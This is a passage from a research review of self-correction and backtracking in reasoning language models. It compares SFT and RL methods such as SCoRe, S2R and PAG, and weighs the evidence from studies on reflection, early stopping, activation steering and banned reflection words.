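| SCoRe | 61.9 | 32.0 | 63.9 | 35.2 |
| PAG | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.2 | 36.7 |

Plain RL on two attempts collapsed here too: the Qwen model soon stopped changing its answers. SCoRe partly prevented this but was no more accurate than plain RL, so the benefit of its two stages may depend on the model or implementation details. PAG scored highest on both models, although its lead on Llama came from better first answers, since it gained 1.6 points between attempts and SCoRe gained 3.2.

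### Writing an answer and deciding whether to keep it

SCoRe's model improved mostly by deciding better when to change an answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* that this decision is what RL improves in general. They divide a reasoning model's behaviour into sampling, which produces a candidate answer with its reasoning, and deciding whether to stop or try again. The same network does both, so the division is a tool for analysis.

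Let $p$ be the probability that a candidate is right, $c$ the probability of stopping after a right one, and $w$ the probability of trying again after a wrong one. If the candidates are independent, the final accuracy is

$$\frac{p\,c}{1 - p(1-c) - (1-p)\,w}.$$

If a model has a $p = 0.2$ chance of answering correctly on each attempt and always stops after a right answer, its final accuracy is 20% if it never rejects a wrong answer, and 33% if it rejects half of its wrong answers and tries again each time.

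Zhao and colleagues then examine how training affects sampling and deciding. In RL, the whole attempt has one advantage, which multiplies the gradients for both. Many RL methods also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, and this penalty is a sum over tokens. A candidate of 300 tokens contributes 300 terms, while a decision contributes one. The penalty therefore mostly limits changes to sampling, and the reward can still change how the model decides. They liken SFT to such a penalty without a reward. SFT pulls the model towards the example texts, which consist almost entirely of sampling, and gives no separate credit for a good decision to try again, so the model learns to write reflective text but not when to act on it.

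In the worked example, the model is asked for 7 × 8. It answers 54, tries again, answers 56 and stops, and the whole response has an advantage of 0.5. The gradient from the reward is +0.099 for trying again after a wrong answer, +0.050 for stopping after a right one, and −0.099 for sampling right answers. The last value is negative because the successful response also contains the wrong 54, and RL reinforces that too. The gradients from the penalty are −0.079, −0.002 and −0.186, in the same order.

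The argument has weak points. The example gives the penalty full weight, but its coefficient in the experiments was 0.001, which would make it negligible compared with the reward. Counting tokens doesn't distinguish RL from SFT, because the reward gradient also has hundreds of terms for sampling and one for the decision. SFT does give each decision a target, which is why it worked on traces with retreats in Wei and Kim's graph. A simpler explanation is that only RL tests the model's decisions on candidates it has just written.

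Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 problems multiplying a four-digit number by a five-digit number. They then tested it on multiplying three-digit numbers by numbers of three to nine digits, with 100 problems per length. The table gives accuracy in percent by the length of the second number.

| Training | 3 digits | 5 digits | 6 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
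| None | 74 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| SFT on direct solutions | 75 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| SFT on traces with corrections | 96 | 94 | 49 | 4 | 0 |
| RL | 98 | 92 | 90 | 72 | 34 |

SFT on traces with corrections matched RL on numbers of up to five digits but did much worse on longer ones. Both models almost always stopped after a right answer. The RL model still rejected 40% to 60% of its wrong answers even on the longest numbers, while the SFT model's rate dropped to nearly zero.

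On the longer numbers, RL's advantage seems to come mainly from sampling, although Zhao and colleagues attribute its better generalisation mainly to its decisions. The SFT model solved 4% of the seven-digit problems, so if it hardly ever rejected an answer, about 4% of its first candidates were right. By the paper's own formula, rejecting half of the wrong ones would have raised its accuracy only to about 8%, far below the RL model's 72%. Most of the gap at that length must therefore come from sampling. The experiment is still good evidence that judgement learned by SFT breaks down on unfamiliar problems.

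### Joining imitation and reinforcement learning

If SFT can introduce the form of self-correction and RL can make it work, a developer may want to use both. In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled five solutions to each MATH problem from the model they were going to train. Each training trace put up to three wrong solutions before a right one, with more attempts for harder problems and a written check after each solution. To produce the checks, they prompted language models to test an answer without solving the problem again, for example by substituting it into the original equation. They kept the wrong solutions in the text but excluded them from the loss. After SFT on 3,100 to 4,600 of these traces, they trained each model with RL on about 10,000 problems.

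The controls without this reflection stage used SFT on either the dataset's original solutions or an equal number of long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. Scores are percentages on MATH-500. The RL used outcome rewards.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 51.2 | 51.0 |
| SFT on original solutions | 31.0 | 41.2 | 58.0 |
| SFT on QwQ traces | 51.4 | 60.4 | 80.2 |
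| SFT on S2R traces | 49.6 | 61.2 | 81.6 |
| SFT on S2R traces, then RL | 55.0 | 64.8 | 84.4 |

The increase from 51.0% to 81.6% is less impressive than it looks, because Liu and colleagues measured 69.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B without further training when they gave it only the question. Training on the S2R traces worked about as well as training on QwQ's, although the S2R traces came mostly from the model itself. Ma and colleagues did not run RL after either control, so their results don't show whether the reflection stage gave RL a better starting point.

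RL improved the corrections in different ways for different models. Qwen2.5-Math corrected 6.5% of its wrong first answers before RL and 13.6% after. Qwen2 corrected about 20% both before and after, but the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones fell from 8.4% to 3.9%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites S2R as showing that RL, and not SFT, makes self-correction usable. However, SFT raised overall accuracy more than RL did in both Qwen models.

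Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, started with models that already reflect, mostly distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered mathematics problems and then criticised its own answers. The researchers kept the critiques that agreed with the answer key and trained the model to write them, given the problem and its own answer. For comparison, they trained a control on an equal number of the model's own correct solutions.

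| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 55.6 | 39.4 | 91.9 |
| 7B, own solutions | 57.9 | 40.2 | 89.8 |
| 7B, own critiques | 60.2 | 45.4 | 92.4 |
| 7B, own critiques, then RL | 63.1 | 48.1 | 92.2 |
| 14B, none | 70.4 | 50.0 | 92.4 |
| 14B, own solutions | 70.4 | 52.1 | 92.4 |
| 14B, own critiques | 71.3 | 53.8 | 93.4 |

Training on critiques beat the control by 2 to 5 points on the 7B model and by 1 to 2 points on the 14B model. The average gain on a 1.5B model was under a point. The scores measure how well the models solve problems directly, a task that was not in the training data, so practice at judging solutions seems to help a little with writing them.

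In the RL stage, a strong language model such as GPT-4o scores the reflection in each attempt from 0 to 10. Reflection that approves a wrong step or rejects a right one gets at most 2. The evidence that this reward helps is thin. In a comparison on a 1.5B model, training with both this reward and one for correct answers reached a peak of nearly 49% on AIME 2024, while training with either alone levelled off at 42% to 44%. In the main results, however, the same model scores 44.2% with the full method.

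Wang and colleagues also had the 7B model criticise and correct another model's AIME answers. The other model had solved 23.3% of the problems. The untrained critic lowered this to 20.0%, training on critiques raised it to 33.3%, and RL raised it to 50.0%. The final critic does better alone, solving 63.1% of the problems without the other model's answers.

RL with outcome rewards doesn't always preserve what a model learned in a fine-tuning warm-up. In *MetaAct-RL*, Xi, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Llama models on traces in which one model solves a problem, another criticises the solution and the first revises it. Ordinary RL then reduced criticism from 31.9% to 25.4% of the steps, and revision from 2.7% to 1.2%. To counter this, the researchers rewarded longer correct answers and started half of the RL attempts just after a wrong step. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then scored 38.3%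 on MATH, compared with 36.2% after the warm-up alone and 31.6% for RL with neither criticism nor revision. For the 1B model, starting those attempts after ordinary steps instead of wrong ones lowered the MATH score from 25.0% to 23.0%.

### Doubt without the answer key

A program that uses the answer key to build a trace backtracks only from wrong branches, so every doubt expressed in the trace is justified. When the model solves a new problem, it has no key and must judge whether a branch is wrong. ASTRO's model, for instance, learned to check its solutions but accepted one with an impossible walking speed. Even after RL, the checks by S2R's Qwen2.5-Math model were right only 66.5% of the time.

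False doubts also do more harm as a model improves. SCoRe's model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers and changed about 2.3% of its right answers to wrong ones. At a first-attempt accuracy of 60%, revision at these rates raises accuracy by 4.4 points. If the two rates stayed the same, the gain would vanish at a first-attempt accuracy of about 86%, and at 90% revision would lower accuracy by more than half a point. A warm-up that makes a weak model more accurate by teaching it to doubt its answers could therefore make a strong model less accurate.

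Changing the mixture of examples doesn't solve this. When Kumar and colleagues added right-right pairs to the STaR data, the share of answers that went from right to wrong fell from 19.6% to 2.2%, but the share that went from wrong to right also halved. The model had become more reluctant to change any answer, but no better at telling which ones were wrong. Adding right-right pairs to the Pair-SFT data stopped the corrections altogether.

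Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, had other models argue against the answers of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B. When the original answer was right and the challenge wrong, Qwen ended on the right answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma 25.1%. When the challenger was right, Qwen ended on the right answer 84.1% of the time and Gemma 93.2%, mainly because both tended to give in whether or not the challenge was right. SCoRe training made their first answers more accurate, but they still gave up correct answers about as often. Rewarding models for correctly judging which answer is right looks more promising.

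In Abbasloo and Cheng's method, the model answers, argues against its answer whether or not it is right, judges that argument, and answers again. Training scores the judgment and the answers against an answer key that the model never sees. Models trained this way gave up correct answers less often than conventionally trained ones. Averaged over eleven challengers, the difference was 25.3 percentage points for Qwen and 36.1 for Gemma. A challenger always raises the objection in this test, so the results are weaker evidence about whether a model can notice its own errors unprompted.

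## Whether written reflection changes the answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then check it several times before they stop. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this checking changes the answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Four were trained with RL and four by distillation. The problems came from AIME 2024 and 2025, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and a set of 83 AMC problems.

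The language model gpt-oss-120b read each reasoning text and listed the lines that gave an answer or were only a trivial step from one, such as adding two known numbers. A separate program then marked each candidate answer as right or wrong. Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. Human participants checked 426 of the candidate answers and accepted 94%, but this check doesn't measure how many answers the model missed.

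### After the first answer

More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The rest turned a right answer into a wrong one or replaced one wrong answer with another. The table shows averages across the five benchmarks.

| Model | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it |
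|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 8,692 | 2,240 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 5,061 | 894 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 6,149 | 1,259 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 7,918 | 3,305 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 7,900 | 2,633 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3,763 | 1,005 |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 9,465 | 6,477 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 7,189 | 3,114 |

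Reflection raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3.5 points and used 15% to 41% of the tokens. In 3 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, the final answers were less accurate than the first ones.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because a single correction can fix an answer even if the model's other five reflections only confirm it. Qwen3-8B gave about seven candidate answers per MATH-500 problem, or about six reflections, and its accuracy rose from 92.2% to 97.4%. That rise removed two thirds of the errors but required a net correction in fewer than 1% of reflections. On AIME 2024, the same model's accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 82.1%. Some of these gains may not be real, since an intermediate result that the extractor mistook for an answer would look like an error that the model later corrected.

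The models also reflected more on easier problems. Magistral gave 9.32 candidate answers per problem on MATH-500 and 3.85 on the harder AIME 2024. Kang and colleagues conclude that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. But on a hard problem, a model may do most of its searching before it has any answer to check, and counting candidate answers misses that searching.

### Training on traces with more reflection

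Models still improve a great deal when they train on reflective traces. To find out why, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on traces with different amounts of reflection. They started with traces by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B in which the correct answer appeared more than six times. They cut these after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth candidate answer, then had the original model write the final solution. The six datasets had 28 million tokens each. The traces with one candidate answer covered 6,754 problems, and the longer traces with six covered 3,405.

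The students did better with six candidate answers per trace than with one. The table breaks down the gain in percentage points, averaged over both students.

| Source of the traces | Total gain | From better first answers | From later corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 | 3.75 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.80 | 2.65 | 1.15 |

Most of the gain appeared in the first answer. With the Qwen3-8B traces, the students wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per solution, which added only 0.3 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that a trace with more reflections shows several ways to solve the same problem, which helps a student solve new ones.

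A model fine-tuned on reflective traces may become more accurate and reflect more, even if the reflection contributes little to its accuracy. This complicates the claim that SFT on such traces teaches self-correction. Comparisons of final accuracy can't separate the effect of reflection from that of better first attempts, which could explain part of ASTRO's lead over its control.

However, the students had little chance to learn from these traces how to correct mistakes. Every trace solved its problem wherever it was cut, so its candidate answers were apparently all correct, and the added reflections only confirmed them.

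A second experiment addresses this objection. Kang and colleagues took about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written one trace that corrected a wrong answer and another that only confirmed a right one. They varied the share of problems for which the student was trained on the correcting trace. In the table, "corrected" is how often a wrong candidate answer was immediately followed by a right one.

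| Share of corrective traces | Llama, accuracy | Llama, corrected | Qwen, accuracy | Qwen, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9% | 5.0% | 44.1% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 27.3% | 5.8% | 43.1% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 25.6% | 5.0% | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 26.6% | 5.3% | 44.1% | 3.6% |

No column shows a trend. Training on thousands of worked corrections made neither student better at correcting itself. The traces contained Qwen3-8B's mistakes rather than the student's own, a mismatch that also undermined SFT in the experiments that led to SCoRe. Kang and colleagues also did not run RL on these students, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit that appears only after RL. Some of the warm-ups on puzzles and web search did little for accuracy until RL followed.

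RL alone produced the same pattern. Kang and colleagues compared two open models before and after RL on mathematics. In the 7B model, RL improved first answers by 7.7 points and increased the contribution of reflection by 0.1 points. In the 32B model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

### Stopping early

If reflection rarely changes the answer, a developer could save tokens by cutting it off. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect when Qwen3-8B had written its first candidate answer, and ended the reasoning there. This saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The loss of 3.8 points is close to the 3.5 points that reflection added for this model in the earlier count, which makes that count more credible.

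They then added a second small model, which read only the problem and predicted whether a correction was likely. When it predicted one, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third candidate answer. This version used 24.5% fewer tokens and scored 81.8%, a loss of 2.9 points.

That drop in accuracy means about a fifth more wrong answers. On MATH-500, stopping at the first answer saved half the tokens but more than doubled the error rate, from 2.6% to 5.6%. For a user who needs a reliable answer, the checking may be worth the extra tokens, even though most of it is redundant.

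### Backtracking before the first answer

On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 10,723 tokens before its first candidate answer. It could abandon several approaches before giving that answer, and they would all count as part of the first try. Backtracking could therefore still be important, despite the finding that first answers matter most.

*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* counts backtracks over the whole text. The researchers started with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned from R1's traces to reflect. They trained one copy with GRPO and another by SFT on correct traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B, using the same physics problems for both. They had each model try each of 80 new problems 100 times.

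The search for backtracks used 13 patterns of clearly corrective language, such as "Wait, no" and "I made a mistake", and excluded looser words such as "Hmm" and "Actually".

| | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 39.4% | 54.1% | 58.4% |
| Tokens per attempt | 7,148 | 7,136 | 8,361 |
| Backtracks per attempt | 24.2 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
| Backtracks per successful attempt | 12.9 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
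| Backtracks per failed attempt | 31.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |

After RL, more of the backtracking occurs in successful attempts. The researchers take this as a sign that the model spends more effort on problems it can solve.

RL probably did change the model's behaviour, although a simpler explanation is that the RL model solved harder problems, which need more backtracking anyway. This could account for the whole shift only if the additional successes averaged about 41 backtracks each. The starting model's failed attempts averaged only 31.4, and RL would be expected to turn the failures with less backtracking into successes first. Comparing the two models' backtracking on the same problems would be better evidence.

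The researchers think the SFT model wrote longer texts because it imitated its teacher's wordiness. They seem to have checked the 13 patterns only on texts from the other two models, so the patterns may miss some ways of announcing a correction that the SFT model picked up.

The SFT model backtracked least and scored highest on these problems, so more backtracking doesn't indicate a better model. But on problems adapted from textbooks and lecture notes, the RL model solved 14.4% and the SFT model 10.1%. The study doesn't report backtrack counts for those problems, so it's unclear whether backtracking contributed to the difference.

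### Cutting out failed branches

Counts like these can't show whether backtracking causes success or failure. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of failed branches by editing the text. They took wrong solutions to American competition problems, 80 by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by gpt-oss-120b, and had another model mark where each failed branch began. They then had the model that wrote each solution continue eight times from three versions of the text. One kept the failed branch, one stopped just before it, and one replaced it with a short summary.

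| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing a failed branch from the context raised the chance of a correct answer by 8 to 14 percentage points. Feng and colleagues conclude that models do not fully "unsee" their earlier mistakes. This supports Yang and colleagues' objection to search traces, which keep abandoned branches in the context. Summaries of the failed branch never did better than removing it, so telling the models that an approach had failed gave no measurable advantage.

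Part of the effect may come from the choice of texts. All of them ended in a wrong answer, so returning to any earlier point might remove some of the mistakes. A control that cut the same amount of text from somewhere else would have tested this. The experiment also doesn't show that backtracking is harmful, because it compares backing out of a dead end with never entering it, which is no longer possible for a model already in one.

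### Making a model reconsider

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO and looked for changes of strategy in the middle of a solution. On MATH-500, the 1.5B Qwen model was right in 14.4% of the solutions with such a change and 32.7% of those without. Comparing solutions to the same problem reduced the gap from 18 points to about 8, so problem difficulty explains much of it.

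They then ran each problem again with an added instruction to reconsider. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% over 320,000 pairs of attempts. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong.

These numbers amount to 23% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones, so the model was no more likely to change its result when it was wrong. The gain looks like successful self-correction, but it occurred only because two thirds of the answers were wrong to begin with.

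### Changing the model's confidence

Researchers can also intervene on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, using three 32B models, two trained with RL and one distilled from R1. In 84% to 89% of the reasoning texts, the model proposed only one distinct answer, although it stated an answer 6 to 10 times on average. So the pattern Kang and colleagues found persists in newer models and outside mathematics.

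After each proposed answer, Cheng and colleagues asked the model for its confidence from 0 to 9. They split the cases into a high-confidence group $M^+$ and a low-confidence group $M^-$ and took the difference between the average activations $h$:

$$v = \frac{1}{|M^+|}\sum_{p \in M^+} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|M^-|}\sum_{q \in M^-} h(q).$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations raises the model's reported confidence, and subtracting one lowers that confidence. Both changes also affect backtracking. Adding $v$ right after a proposed answer lowered the probability that the next word would be one like "Wait" or "But" by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points.

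They also applied a weaker push to every token after a proposed answer. Increasing confidence led to about four fewer later proposals and saved 1,323 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. This agrees with the early-stopping results.

Pushing from the start of the reasoning may be riskier. Olmo 3's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, but was 79.2% when the push began after 5,000 tokens. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early confidence makes the model commit to a bad step when it should backtrack. That would fit the view that backtracking matters most before the first answer, but the fall amounts to six attempts out of 120. In the distilled model, waiting lowered the AIME score.

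The two models trained with RL also tended to settle on an answer when this internal confidence was high, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.64, compared with zero in the distilled model. RL may teach a model to stop when it is confident, while a distilled model may copy how long its teacher spends checking. Three models are too few to establish this, and Cheng and colleagues propose tracking the correlation during training.

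Being able to trigger or suppress a model's backtracking doesn't make the model better at using it. In *ChainSearch* (2026), the activations of small models trained on a search task contained information about whether the models were on the right track. Pushing the activations along the direction that represented this did not consistently improve the models' reasoning.

### Banning the words

A cruder test is to stop a model from writing words such as "wait". Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) did this with two models distilled from R1 in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*. On AIME 2024, single-attempt accuracy rose from 21.6% to 23.4% for the 7B model and fell from 15.1% to 10.1% for the 1.5B model. The models could still check their work using different words, much as student models still learned from traces without reflection words.

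These scores are weak evidence about long reasoning, because Yu and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens. DeepSeek reported 55.5% for the same 7B model on the same exam. The list of banned words also included ordinary ones such as "I", "we" and "let".

Some evidence suggests that reflective wording accompanies real uncertainty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small programs that predict a model's final answer from its activations while it is still reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses that also contained a large shift in the probes' predictions. But the results were inconsistent on whether the wording and the shifts came at the same moment.

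### Beyond short answers

Competition problems may understate the value of reflection because they are graded only on a short final answer. If a model finds a gap in its argument, repairs it and reaches the same number, Kang and colleagues count the reflection as a confirmation. In a proof, the same repair could determine whether the work is correct. A long program can contain several independent mistakes, and fixing one is useful even if the others remain.

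Reflection is also more useful for some kinds of question than others. In Boppana and colleagues' experiments, stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on general-knowledge questions but only 30% on graduate-level science questions, with similar accuracy. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that backtracking lowered accuracy on factual questions, where the models reasoned too much by default, and raised it on arithmetic with altered rules, where they reasoned too little.
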